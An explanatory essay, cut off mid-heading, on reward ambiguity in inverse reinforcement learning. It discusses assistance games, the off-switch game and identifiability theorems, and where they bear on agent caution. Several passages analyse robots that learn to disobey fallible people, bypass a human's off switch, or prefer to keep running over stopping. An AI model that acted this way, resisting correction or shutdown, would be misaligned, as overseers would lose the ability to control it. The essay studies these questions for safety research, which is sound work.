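# Reward ambiguity that behaviour cannot resolve, and whether it keeps an agent cautious

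## The question and the ideas it rests on

Reward ambiguity arises when several goals explain the same behaviour equally well. It matters for machines that learn what people want by watching what they do. Such a machine, called an agent, starts out unsure of the goal and usually grows surer as it watches. Some doubt may always remain, because everything the agent could still observe would fit all the remaining goals equally well.

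An agent that is unsure what people want has reasons to be careful. It may ask before acting, or let someone switch it off, since the person may know that its plan is a bad one. Ordinary doubt shrinks as the agent learns, and these reasons weaken with it, so an agent that has watched people for years may see little point in asking them anything. Ambiguity that no amount of watching removes might therefore be a good thing, because it could keep the agent somewhat careful permanently. But it could also remain in the agent's beliefs without ever affecting a decision.

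### Inferring a goal from behaviour

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or step, according to how good it is by the person's lights. A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation. The usual way to connect them is to add up the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on that a policy collects over time, counting later ones a little less:

value of a policy = expected total of r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …, with β between 0 and 1.

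A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy has a higher value.

Ordinary planning starts from a reward function and looks for an optimal policy. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the examples of an economist who watches workers choose between job offers and an engineer who records expert helicopter pilots. In both cases the data contain situations and actions but not rewards. The method also works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

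An agent would infer a reward instead of copying the behaviour mainly because a copied policy covers only the situations in the record, while a reward function lets the agent plan in new ones. Those new situations are also where a wrong reward causes harm.

Ng and Russell named the central difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. Their simplest case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every term in the sum above is then zero, so every policy has value zero and all are equally optimal. Under this reward, a commuter who drives straight to work and one who circles a roundabout all day both behave optimally. The zero reward is therefore always a possible solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, and a longer record of behaviour cannot rule it out. The person's reward function is unidentifiable from such data,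 meaning that even an unlimited amount of it would not determine the function.

Ng and Russell responded with a heuristic for choosing the reward function that best separates the observed policy from other policies. This introduces an inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to pick one of several solutions that fit the data equally well. The heuristic gives the agent a definite reward to optimise, but no evidence that the person shares it.

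The zero reward is easy to rule out. Many later methods assume that people choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. Under this assumption, a person whose reward was zero everywhere would act at random, so any consistent pattern in their behaviour is evidence against the zero reward. Other ambiguities remain under this assumption, and theorems classify them.

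An agent can also decline to pick. In the Bayesian version of the method, which Rawat and Rust trace to work by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, it keeps a probability for every candidate reward function. The prior holds these probabilities before the agent sees the behavioural data (demonstrations, choices and comparisons), and the posterior holds them afterwards. For two candidates A and B, Bayes' rule gives

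posterior odds of B against A = prior odds × (probability of the data under B ÷ probability of the data under A).

If two candidate reward functions make the data equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them stay at their prior value, however many observations there are. Residual ambiguity is the set of reward functions that still fit all the available behavioural data. The agent's relative confidence in the members of that set comes only from its prior.

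### Learning first, or learning while helping

One way to use an inferred reward is to learn it first and optimise it afterwards. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on LessWrong, describes a naive version of this plan that alignment researchers once discussed. They would infer a reward function that represents human values from a huge database of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise it. The AI learns nothing more about the reward once this training begins.

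*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the person and the agent as players in one continuing game, now known as an assistance game. At the start, a reward parameter θ is drawn at random from a prior that both players know. The person sees θ and the agent does not. Both then act, watch each other's actions and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The agent always aims to maximise the person's reward, and only its beliefs about that reward change. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should therefore learn to make coffee for that person, without coming to want coffee itself. The person also has a reason to teach the agent, and may accept a slightly worse result now to make θ easier to infer.

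Assistance games were long confined to toy problems, and researchers are still working on scaling them up. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that several earlier studies had around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, while its own environment has roughly 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version, in which the person's preferences may change from round to round.

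The two-phase plan is a special case of the assistance game in which the person leaves halfway through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which the person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely at first. In the learning phase, the person makes two items while the robot watches. In the deployment phase, the robot works alone and can make either 50 of each item or 90 of one kind. Suppose the person makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each item when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise.

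If the robot sees two staples, it can infer only that θ is below 1/3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that can learn nothing more does best, on average, by acting on the mean of its beliefs about θ. That mean is 1/6, so the robot makes 90 staples. The remaining uncertainty does no harm here, because for any θ below 1/3 the 90 staples are worth more than 60, while 50 of each are worth exactly 50, so making 90 staples is always the best choice.

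Suppose instead that the person makes one of each. The mean of θ is now 1/2, so the robot makes 50 of each. If the true θ is 0.35, that output is worth 50, while 90 staples would have been worth 58.5. The same kind of leftover doubt now reduces the person's reward by 8.5, because the robot has options the person did not have, and the best of those options differs between the remaining candidates for θ. The robot could have asked the person if the game had still been running.

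### Where caution comes from, and why it fades

An agent is cautious when it gives up some expected reward, under its best guess, to ask first, keep options open, accept correction or shutdown, or avoid unfamiliar outcomes. A robot that keeps to the path because the path is shorter is not being cautious, since it gives up no expected reward.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known argument that doubt makes an agent cautious. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. If the person never errs, waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative.

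Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +4 with probability 3/4 and −4 with probability 1/4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2 and waiting has an expected value of 3, so the robot gains 1 by leaving the switch alone. This gain is a value of information, meaning how much better the agent expects to do if it learns something before acting. If the robot watches people for longer and lowers the probability of −4 to 1 in 100, acting is worth 3.92, waiting is worth 3.96, and the gain drops to 0.04. The robot still prefers to wait, but a trivial delay would make it prefer to act at once.

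People do err, and that makes the effect sharper. For a bell-shaped belief about U, with mean μ and variance σ², the off-switch analysis gives the robot's incentive to wait as

incentive = σ² × k − |μ| × c.

Here k measures how strongly the person's permission depends on U, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot learns, σ² and the first term both approach zero. The second term can remain, and then a confident robot does better by bypassing a fallible person. This is sometimes the right result. For example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

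In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot receiving orders over many rounds. In each round, a somewhat error-prone person ordered one of ten actions, and the robot treated the order as evidence about the person's reward before choosing for itself. The robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the optimal orders. Milli and colleagues also proved that this happens whenever the robot's estimate converges on the true reward parameters.

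That proviso held in the simulation because every round offered actions with freshly drawn features, so no part of the person's reward stayed hidden for long. It can fail when the reward is unidentifiable, and the proof then doesn't establish whether obedience fades or lasts.

Daniel Filan suggested to Dylan Hadfield-Menell on the podcast AXRP that a system learning from human behaviour must eventually learn all that behaviour can teach it: "At some point you use up all the bits". Hadfield-Menell replied that people's preferences may drift, which would keep creating new uncertainty. He added that if the system had set up its inference correctly and truly removed its uncertainty, it would no longer need an off switch. This second reply applies to an agent that ends up certain, but an agent can also learn everything behaviour can teach it and be left with two possible goals, in which case it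 may be wrong.

Designers could make an agent more doubtful than its evidence warrants. In the off-switch analysis, however, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports, and pushing the uncertainty well beyond that point makes the robot more deferential and less useful. Residual ambiguity is appealing partly because an agent that reasons correctly from its data will have it without designers having to add it.

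### The garden

For example, a delivery robot might learn from a large record of human deliveries, all made along paths. None of those trips offered a shortcut across a garden, so the record doesn't show whether people would avoid one. Two reward functions, A and B, both fit this record and differ only in how they treat gardens. A gives no penalty for crossing a garden, while B gives a penalty of 10, perhaps because the owners mind about their flowers.

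One day a new route offers a choice. The robot can stay on the path, or it can cut across a garden and save 2. Taking the path as the zero point, the options compare like this:

| Option | Value under A | Value under B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the path | 0 | 0 |
| Cut across the garden | 2 | −8 |

Let p be the prior probability of B. The record is equally probable under both reward functions, so by Bayes' rule p is also the posterior probability of B, and more deliveries along paths would not change it. What the robot should do depends on p, on its decision rule and on whether it can ask anyone.

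The example assumes that the robot's model allows for the possibility that gardens might matter, which real systems' models may lack. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out features the person cares about obeys less than it should. A robot with no concept of gardens would have no uncertainty about whether they matter. Hadfield-Menell describes a related problem, in which designers tune a robot's reward on dirt paths and grass and then send the robot to Hawaii, where there is lava. The value they assign to lava cannot affect the robot's behaviour during development, so good behaviour at that stage is no evidence that the value is right.

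The main objection to relying on this kind of ambiguity for caution is that A and B agree about every route the robot has seen. On those routes, a robot that takes both seriously drives exactly like one that has never considered B. It has no reason to ask which is correct, since neither answer would change its route. The ambiguity can affect what the robot does only when a garden lies in the way. This requires a distribution shift, a difference between the situations the data came from and those the agent now faces. Rawat and Rust confirm that reward functions which fit behaviour equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. Even after such a shift, the ambiguity does not guarantee caution. A robot that still considers both candidates may stop and ask, or keep to the path, but one whose learning method already settled on A merely because it was simpler will drive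 across the flowers.

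## Theorems on what behaviour leaves undetermined

In the garden example, reward functions A and B fit the same record and lead to the same driving until a garden lies in the way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows how general this pattern is. Its framework compares what a source of data can show about a reward with what an agent needs to know about it.

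### What the data show and what the agent needs

A data source can be treated as a function f that takes a reward function and returns all the data that a person with that reward would ever produce. If f returns the same data for two reward functions, they belong to the same group, and no learning method can use that data to tell them apart. A use of the reward is also a function, g. For a robot that plans, g takes a reward function and returns the policies that are optimal under it. Reward functions for which g returns the same policies also form a group, and it makes no difference to the robot's planning which member of that group it has learned.

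The ambiguity of f is harmless for g if, for every pair of reward functions R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Skalse and colleagues say that g tolerates the ambiguity of f when every group of f lies inside a group of g. If a group of f is spread over two groups of g, the robot can have perfect data and still learn a reward with the wrong optimal policies, depending on its inductive bias.

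For the delivery robot, f returns deliveries along paths, and A and B are in the same group. This ambiguity is tolerable when planning the kinds of route in the record, because A and B have the same optimal policies there, but not when planning routes with gardens. Someone can therefore prove or refute the claim that the ambiguity is irrelevant on the training distribution once they have specified the data source and the use.

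Anything the robot computes from the data alone will be the same for A as for B, so further processing of the data cannot resolve the ambiguity.

### Four changes to a reward

Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the changes that turn one member into another. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in situation s and ending in situation s′. Four kinds of change are enough for most of what follows.

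Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number c:

R₂(s, a, s′) = c × R₁(s, a, s′).

This multiplies the value of every policy by c, so their ranking stays the same.

Potential shaping gives each situation a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to every step:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + βΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose β is 0.9, and the potential is 10 at the depot and 0 everywhere else. Driving into the depot then adds 9 to the reward. Driving out on the next step subtracts 10, which is worth 9 after one step of discounting, so the visit leaves the total reward unchanged. The extra rewards cancel in the same way along any endless route, except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. The robot's choices cannot change that term. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping always preserves the optimal policies.

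S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action and keeps the average the same:

average of R₂(s, a, S′) = average of R₁(s, a, S′), for every s and a.

Here S′ is the next situation, which may be random, and the averages weight each outcome by its probability in the environment. Suppose an action leads to x or y with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for each have a mean of 1, and so do rewards of 11 for x and −9 for y.

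Under masking, R₂ can take any values on a chosen set of steps but equals R₁ on all others. The important set here contains the unreachable steps, which cannot occur from any starting situation. Lava was unreachable on the ground where designers tuned the robot bound for Hawaii, and gardens were unreachable on the recorded delivery routes.

### What each kind of data leaves open

The theorems in the table assume unlimited data and a person who behaves exactly as the learning method supposes.

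| What the agent observes | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run value of every action (the Q-function) | S′-redistribution | 3.1 |
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in each situation | 3.2 |
| A noisily rational policy | S′-redistribution and potential shaping | 3.3 |
| Episodes produced by a noisily rational policy | S′-redistribution, potential shaping and masking of unreachable steps | 3.4 |

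The Q-function gives the expected total reward for taking an action now and then following some policy. Watching a person does not reveal this function, but even knowing it would not determine how reward is distributed among the possible next states, because it contains only averages over those states. A policy computed from the Q-function must leave at least as much about the reward undetermined.

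In the standard model of noisy rationality, known as Boltzmann rationality, a person takes each action with a probability proportional to

exp(w × advantage).

An action's advantage is its value minus the best action's value. The number w measures how closely choices follow value. With w = 1, a person takes an action with advantage −2 about one seventh as often as the best action. The frequencies therefore reveal only differences in value between actions in the same situation. Shaping changes the value of every action in a situation by the same amount, so it does not affect the frequencies. In a related model, where the person also values keeping their choices random, exactly the same changes to the reward leave the frequencies unchanged.

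For that related model, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the whole set of compatible rewards, provided that the reward depends only on the situation and the action:

R(s, a) = v(s) + λ log π(a | s) − β × average of v(S′).

Here π(a | s) is the observed probability of action a in situation s, λ is the weight on randomness, and v is essentially any function of the situation. Each choice of v gives a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. Because v acts as the value of each situation, the observer learns which actions are better in a given situation but not how good that situation is. Kang traces the result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and, in the language of machine learning, to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch in 2021.

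A perfectly rational person reveals less about their preferences than one who makes mistakes. If they never take the second-best road, an observer cannot tell whether it is slightly worse or disastrous, whereas a small rate of errors would show how much worse each error is. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that optimal behaviour does not determine the ranking of the other policies, except in the most trivial environments. This could matter once the best road closes, since two rewards that fit the same behaviour may rank the remaining roads in opposite orders.

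Comparisons can be more informative. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a single step and nothing at all, again with Boltzmann noise. If they choose the step with probability p, its reward is

R = (1/w) × log(p ÷ (1 − p)).

With w = 1, choosing the step 73 per cent of the time implies a reward of about 1. Comparisons of this kind leave only the rewards of impossible steps undetermined. If the person can compare only complete episodes, the data also do not determine the rewards of steps that no episode could reach, or rule out shaping with the same potential at every starting state. Skalse and colleagues warn that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the observer doesn't know w, the choices do not determine the scale of the reward, because doubling the reward and halving w gives the same choices.

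### When the ambiguity is irrelevant, and an exception

Every source in the table is enough to find an optimal policy in the environment the data came from. Skalse and Abate prove the stronger result that all rewards that fit noisily rational behaviour rank every policy in that environment in the same order. This proves the main objection from the garden example. If the environment stays the same, the person behaves as the model assumes and the data are unlimited, the remaining doubt about the reward cannot change which policy is best.

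There is an important exception even without a shift. Suppose the environment involves chance and a person compares outcomes without error. Their answers reveal the order of the outcomes but not how far apart the rewards are. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for three outcomes produce the same answers as rewards of 0, 2 and 3. Now let the robot choose between the middle outcome for certain and an equal gamble between the best and the worst. The gamble is worth 1.5 in both cases, while the certain outcome is worth 1 under the first reward and 2 under the second. The robot should therefore gamble under the first and take the certain outcome under the second, but no number of the person's comparisons would reveal which reward is correct.

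Asking the person to compare gambles as well as outcomes would resolve this ambiguity, whereas more comparisons of outcomes alone would add nothing. Skalse and colleagues show that complete preferences between gambles over episodes leave only three things about the reward undetermined: its scale, shaping by a potential that is the same at every starting state, and its values on unreachable steps.

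### When the dynamics change

The dynamics of an environment are the probabilities with which each action leads to each next situation. Suppose the dynamics change so that the action that led to x or y with equal chance now always leads to y. If x and y each have a reward of 1, the action is still worth 1, but if their rewards are 11 and −9, which fitted the old behaviour equally well, it is now worth −9.

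The figure of −9 is arbitrary. For any number L, a reward of L for y and 2 − L for x has a mean of 1 under the old dynamics, so it fits the old behaviour, but it makes the action worth L under the new dynamics. Theorem 4.2 extends this to whole environments. Given any true reward, any two sets of dynamics and any list of target values, there is a reward function that fits the old data as well as the true one and has the target values wherever the dynamics have changed. In the proof, two different probability distributions over outcomes give two independent linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new, and two such equations always have a common solution.

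Skalse and Abate show that rewards which fit the same behaviour can differ as much as possible in how they rank policies (1 on a scale from 0 to 1) after any change in the dynamics, even one that affects only a single situation. In their example, a robot that tries to move right on a slippery grid ends up to the right, above right or below right with equal chance. Its average reward is 1 if each of those squares gives 1, and also if the square straight ahead gives −1 and each diagonal one gives 2. With the signs reversed for leftward moves, the two rewards produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the robot goes where it steers, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

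This is a worst case, and the possible loss depends on the sizes of the rewards. Suppose the chance of y rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. To bring the action's value down from 1 to −9, the rewards would have to be 501 for x and −499 for y. If the robot knows that all rewards lie between −10 and 10, the new value must be between 0.82 and 1.18. A slight shift is therefore dangerous only if the prior allows for enormous rewards that happened to cancel out under the old conditions. A large shift can be dangerous with much smaller rewards, such as 11 and −9.

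Theorem 4.2 also requires rewards that depend on the successor state, the situation in which a step ends. If the reward depends only on the present situation and the action, there is nothing to redistribute and the theorem does not apply. Designers can impose this restriction on the learned reward, but it helps only if the person's own reward has the same form. Someone who sends a robot over a wet floor with a parcel probably cares whether the parcel arrives or falls, which is a fact about the successor state.

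Even then some ambiguity can matter after a shift, because shaping is still possible. Suppose that pushing a gate opens the way to a courtyard half the time, and that the courtyard has a potential of 10. With a discount of 0.9, the shaped reward adds 4.5 to every push (0.9 times half of 10) and subtracts 10 from every action in the courtyard. Under the old dynamics these amounts cancel on average. If the gate then jams, the robot still gets 4.5 for every push but never loses the 10. It could therefore keep pushing the jammed gate, even though its reward fitted the old behaviour perfectly.

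A change in the discount has a similar effect. In the earlier example, a visit to the depot added 9 to the reward and subtracted 10 one step later. With a discount of 0.8 the later loss counts as only 8, so the visit brings a spurious gain of 1, while a discount of 0.99 gives a spurious loss of 0.9. A robot that is more patient than the people it learned from might therefore avoid the depot for no good reason. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount can make shaping affect behaviour in this way, as long as actions have some influence on what happens next.

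### The constant that an off switch exposes

The shift that bears most directly on shutdown is a new option to stop. Suppose a robot has always operated in an environment where it can never stop, and its reward is either 0.1 or −0.1 for every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Every policy runs for ever and collects the same total, so neither reward gives any reason to prefer one policy to another. Adding either constant to ordinary rewards for deliveries also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so behaviour in this environment cannot reveal the constant.

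Now someone installs an off switch, and stopping is worth 0. Continuing is better than stopping by 1 if the reward is 0.1, and worse by 1 if the reward is −0.1. Whether the agent should stop therefore depends entirely on a number that had no effect on its behaviour before.

The two rewards differ by potential shaping, with a potential of 2 in every situation. This adds 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 to each step and turns 0.1 into −0.1. Shaping is supposed to be harmless, but in an environment with endings it is harmless only if the potential is zero at the terminal states, where episodes end. For an episode that ends after n steps, the shaping terms add up to

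βⁿΦ(end) − Φ(s₀).

If Φ(end) is zero, this depends only on the start. Otherwise it depends on when and where the episode ends, which the robot can influence.

A harmless version would keep the potential at 2 while the robot runs and set it to 0 once the robot is off. Pressing the switch would then carry an extra penalty of 2. Continuing would be worth −1 and stopping −2, so continuing would still be better by 1, as under the original reward. The reward of −0.1 per step leaves out this penalty, and no earlier data could reveal the omission because nothing in the old environment ever ended.

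A hidden constant can make the robot unsure whether to keep running, which is the kind of doubt that made it defer in the off-switch game. No record from an environment without endings would reduce that doubt. But real records often contain endings, since people finish jobs and turn machines off, and the robot can learn about the constant from these if its model treats stopping as a choice.

### Three grades of ambiguity

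These results suggest sorting ambiguity by whether it can ever affect a decision and by what would resolve it.

| Grade | Examples | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Never relevant to a choice between policies under a single reward | Positive scaling; potential shaping with zero potential at terminal states | Nothing needs to |
| Relevant after a shift, and resolvable by behaviour observed there | Rewards redistributed between outcomes; unreachable steps; the off-switch constant | Watching people act under the new conditions |
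| Not resolvable by behaviour anywhere | A person's reward and their way of planning | Assumptions about how people plan |

Skalse and Abate prove that scaling and shaping are the only changes to a reward that preserve the ranking of all probability distributions over courses of events. This holds for any dynamics, provided the shaping uses the same discount the agent will use. An agent with one reward function can therefore ignore such differences permanently, but an agent that combines several candidate rewards must account for their scales.

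The garden belongs to the middle grade, at least if people plan well. The robot could learn more from one afternoon of watching owners and couriers near flower beds than from another million deliveries along paths.

### What several environments can settle

A second environment helps in the gate example. A person who knows that the gate is jammed will stop pushing it, which rules out the reward that gives 4.5 for every push.

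If two rewards that depend only on the situation and the action fit the same noisily rational behaviour in one environment, they must differ by a shaping term averaged over that environment's dynamics. If they also fit the behaviour in a second environment, the same difference must be a shaping term under the second set of dynamics too. Few differences meet both conditions when the dynamics are different enough. Cao and colleagues use this idea to show that two suitable environments, or two suitable discounts, can identify the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland and colleagues, 2022) turns the requirement into a condition on the rank of a matrix, which anyone who knows the dynamics can check. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers a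 learner that can set the dynamics itself, and shows that it can recover as much of the reward as is theoretically possible.

The remaining constant is the one that mattered for the off switch. A potential of k in every situation changes every reward by the same amount, (β − 1)k, whatever the dynamics are. If nobody in the environments it observes can stop, a robot could watch people in a thousand of them and still not know whether running is better than stopping. It needs to observe an environment with an ending, and one may be enough.

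Determining rewards that depend on the successor state requires more variety in the outcome probabilities. Each set of probabilities supplies only a single average of the rewards, so two different sets can determine the rewards for two possible outcomes, but the observer needs at least a hundred sets for a hundred outcomes.

Demonstrations under many conditions are hard to collect, so the learner's choice of conditions matters. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose a method that first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate, then selects those that most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. They prove guarantees for transfer to any dynamics, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are available. In their experiments, the method needed significantly fewer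 demonstrations. It resolves the middle grade systematically, and works only because the learner tracks its uncertainty about the reward.

Other methods select one reward by convention. Economists often treat the reward for one action, called the anchor, as known in every situation. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine. Kang shows that if rewards depend only on the situation and the action, an anchor is enough to identify all the other rewards from behaviour in a single environment. Kang describes this as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, which is true as long as the environment stays the same. But suppose designers set the reward for standing still to zero everywhere, although people mind when a robot stands in a doorway. The learned reward will still reproduce the old behaviour, because other rewards shift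 to compensate. Under new dynamics the compensation can fail, as it did at the jammed gate, and the convention becomes an assumption about the person that may be false.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of transfer, for example from drivers on a closed test track to city streets. They state that the reward to be transferred is defined only after someone has fixed a normalisation. Their method solves the equations for both environments together, which makes the result less sensitive to statistical error in the estimate of the original reward but cannot show that the normalisation was right. Belomestny and colleagues use least squares to select a single "canonical" reward, which they present as a chosen representative of the compatible set. The other rewards in the set remain just as compatible with the behaviour.

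Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn the distinction instead. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, using a score with two parts, one meant to be the reward and the other the potential. Kang finds that this recovers the true reward only if the reward depends on the situation alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the environment's situations are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

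*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that for rewards built from a fixed list of features, the squared error in the learned weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The proof assumes that every change in the weights would change behaviour. When that assumption fails, some combinations of weights have no effect on what the person does, and the analysis has to exclude them. More demonstrations from the same environment therefore quickly reduce the uncertainty that behaviour can resolve, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about those combinations.

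### When behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

Every result so far assumes that the observer knows how the person turns a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) dropped this assumption in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They ask whether an observer can infer the reward function and the planner together from behaviour alone, where a planner is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy.

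The observer sees only the person's policy, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. The person might be fully rational and value doing exactly what they do. They might have the opposite reward and a planner that always picks the worst available action by that reward. Or they might value nothing and follow a fixed routine that produces this behaviour. Each pair can match the person in every environment, so a Bayesian agent would keep its prior odds between them however much behaviour it observed.

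A preference for simple hypotheses does not rule out these explanations, absurd as they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of each pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running any planner on its reward yields the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The pair "ignore the reward and follow this policy" with a reward of zero needs only the program for the policy and a few extra lines, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be. A realistic account of human values and biases must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so it will probably be longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes a reward from its exact opposite. According to Skalse and Abate's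 summary of the result, a learner that prefers jointly simple explanations will always face degenerate solutions of this sort.

In a less absurd example, the delivery robot finally sees people walk past gardens, and they always go round. They may care about the flowers, as under B, or they may be indifferent, as under A, but habitually fail to notice shortcuts. The robot could test for this habit by watching them where a shortcut crosses bare ground. If they take it, the robot can still suppose that they overlook only shortcuts across gardens. An explanation that attributes the behaviour to a mistake can always be adjusted in this way. The reasons people give the robot are also behaviour, and to interpret them it needs a model of how people speak.

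Some assumption about planning is unavoidable, but a fairly weak one can be enough in a fixed environment. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner which assumes Boltzmann rationality will still find the right optimal policies if people take every action some of the time and the best actions most often, whatever the exact pattern of their errors. A learner that assumes perfect rationality has no such tolerance for errors. The weaker assumption excludes a person who always picks the worst action, but it also excludes one who habitually overlooks garden shortcuts, because going round isn't the best action under A. If people who overlook shortcuts exist, the robot will conclude that they care about the flowers, and more observations of the same kind will only make it more confident.

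## What an expected-reward maximiser does with doubt it cannot settle

Suppose the delivery robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that the true reward function is B, which penalises crossing gardens, and 0.9 that it is A, which does not. The odds of B against A are 1 to 9. Each delivery is equally probable under both reward functions, so even a million deliveries leave the odds unchanged. If each delivery had been 10 per cent more probable under B, a hundred deliveries would have multiplied the odds by nearly 14,000.

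The remaining doubt therefore comes from the prior. Econometricians face the same problem in models whose parameters the data cannot determine. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that a Bayesian can always analyse such a model if the prior is proper, meaning its probabilities add up to 1, but that for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior.

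### What the data leave to the prior

In an ordinary estimation problem the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015) cites an example by Moon and Schorfheide in which the posterior instead settles into a uniform distribution over an interval that never shrinks. The same can happen with the action that leads to x or y with equal chance. Suppose the robot knows only that each reward lies between −10 and 10, and considers all combinations equally probable. If behaviour then reveals that the two rewards average 1, they must add up to 2, so the reward for y lies between −8 and 10. All values in that range remain equally probable, however long the robot watches. According to *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016), the data generally narrow the possible values to a region, and the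 prior determines the probabilities within it.

The data can still move p, the probability of B, if the prior connects gardens to something the record does contain. Suppose the robot initially believes that 80 per cent of people who care about flowers give cyclists plenty of room, compared with 20 per cent of people who don't care about flowers. If the record shows people giving cyclists plenty of room, the odds of B rise from 1:9 to 4:9, and p rises from 0.1 to about 0.31. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, study this effect, in which data become informative about an unidentified parameter through its prior link to an identified one. But once the robot knows how people treat cyclists, it can learn nothing more about gardens from further data on cyclists, and no delivery record can confirm that the assumed link is real.

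A bad prior is thus a more serious problem here than in ordinary learning, where enough data would correct it. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* makes the same point. Kline and Tamer (2016), in *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models*, avoid the problem by drawing conclusions only about the set of compatible values, without putting a prior on the values inside it. A robot that worked this way would know that the garden penalty is either 0 or 10 but would have no p, so it could not maximise expected reward and would need another decision rule.

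### The averaged reward

A robot that does have a p, and can learn nothing more, has a simple problem to solve. Let d(s, a, s′) be the expected number of times a policy takes a given step, with later occasions discounted. The policy's value under reward function Rᵢ is the sum, over all steps, of d × Rᵢ. If the robot gives Rᵢ probability Pᵢ, the policy's expected value is

Σᵢ Pᵢ × (Σ d × Rᵢ) = Σ d × (Σᵢ Pᵢ × Rᵢ).

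The two sides are equal because d depends on the policy and the environment, not on which reward function is true. The bracket on the right is the averaged reward. A policy that maximises the averaged reward also maximises expected reward over the whole distribution, so the robot acts as if the averaged reward were its known goal.

Ramachandran and Amir prove this result in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for rewards that depend only on the situation. They valued it because it replaces a difficult search over policies with an ordinary planning problem. But it also counts against the hope that doubt will keep an agent careful.

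In the garden, the averaged reward includes a penalty of 10p for crossing. When p is 0.1, that penalty is 1, although the robot is sure that the true penalty is either 0 or 10. It behaves exactly like a robot that is certain the penalty is 1. Crossing saves 2, so its net value is 2 − 10p, and the robot crosses whenever p is below 0.2.

If p is 0.3, the robot keeps to the path even though it assigns A the higher probability. This is a kind of caution, and it lasts as long as p stays the same. But a robot certain of a penalty of 3 would also keep to the path, and neither robot has any reason to ask a question or leave an off switch alone.

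The average also depends on the relative scales of the candidate rewards, which behaviour may not reveal. If every reward in B is tripled and people are a third as sensitive to reward, their choices stay the same. But crossing would then be worth −24 under B, which makes its expected value 2 − 26p. The robot would cross only if p were below about 0.077, so at p = 0.1 it would now stay on the path.

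### Solving the garden when someone can answer

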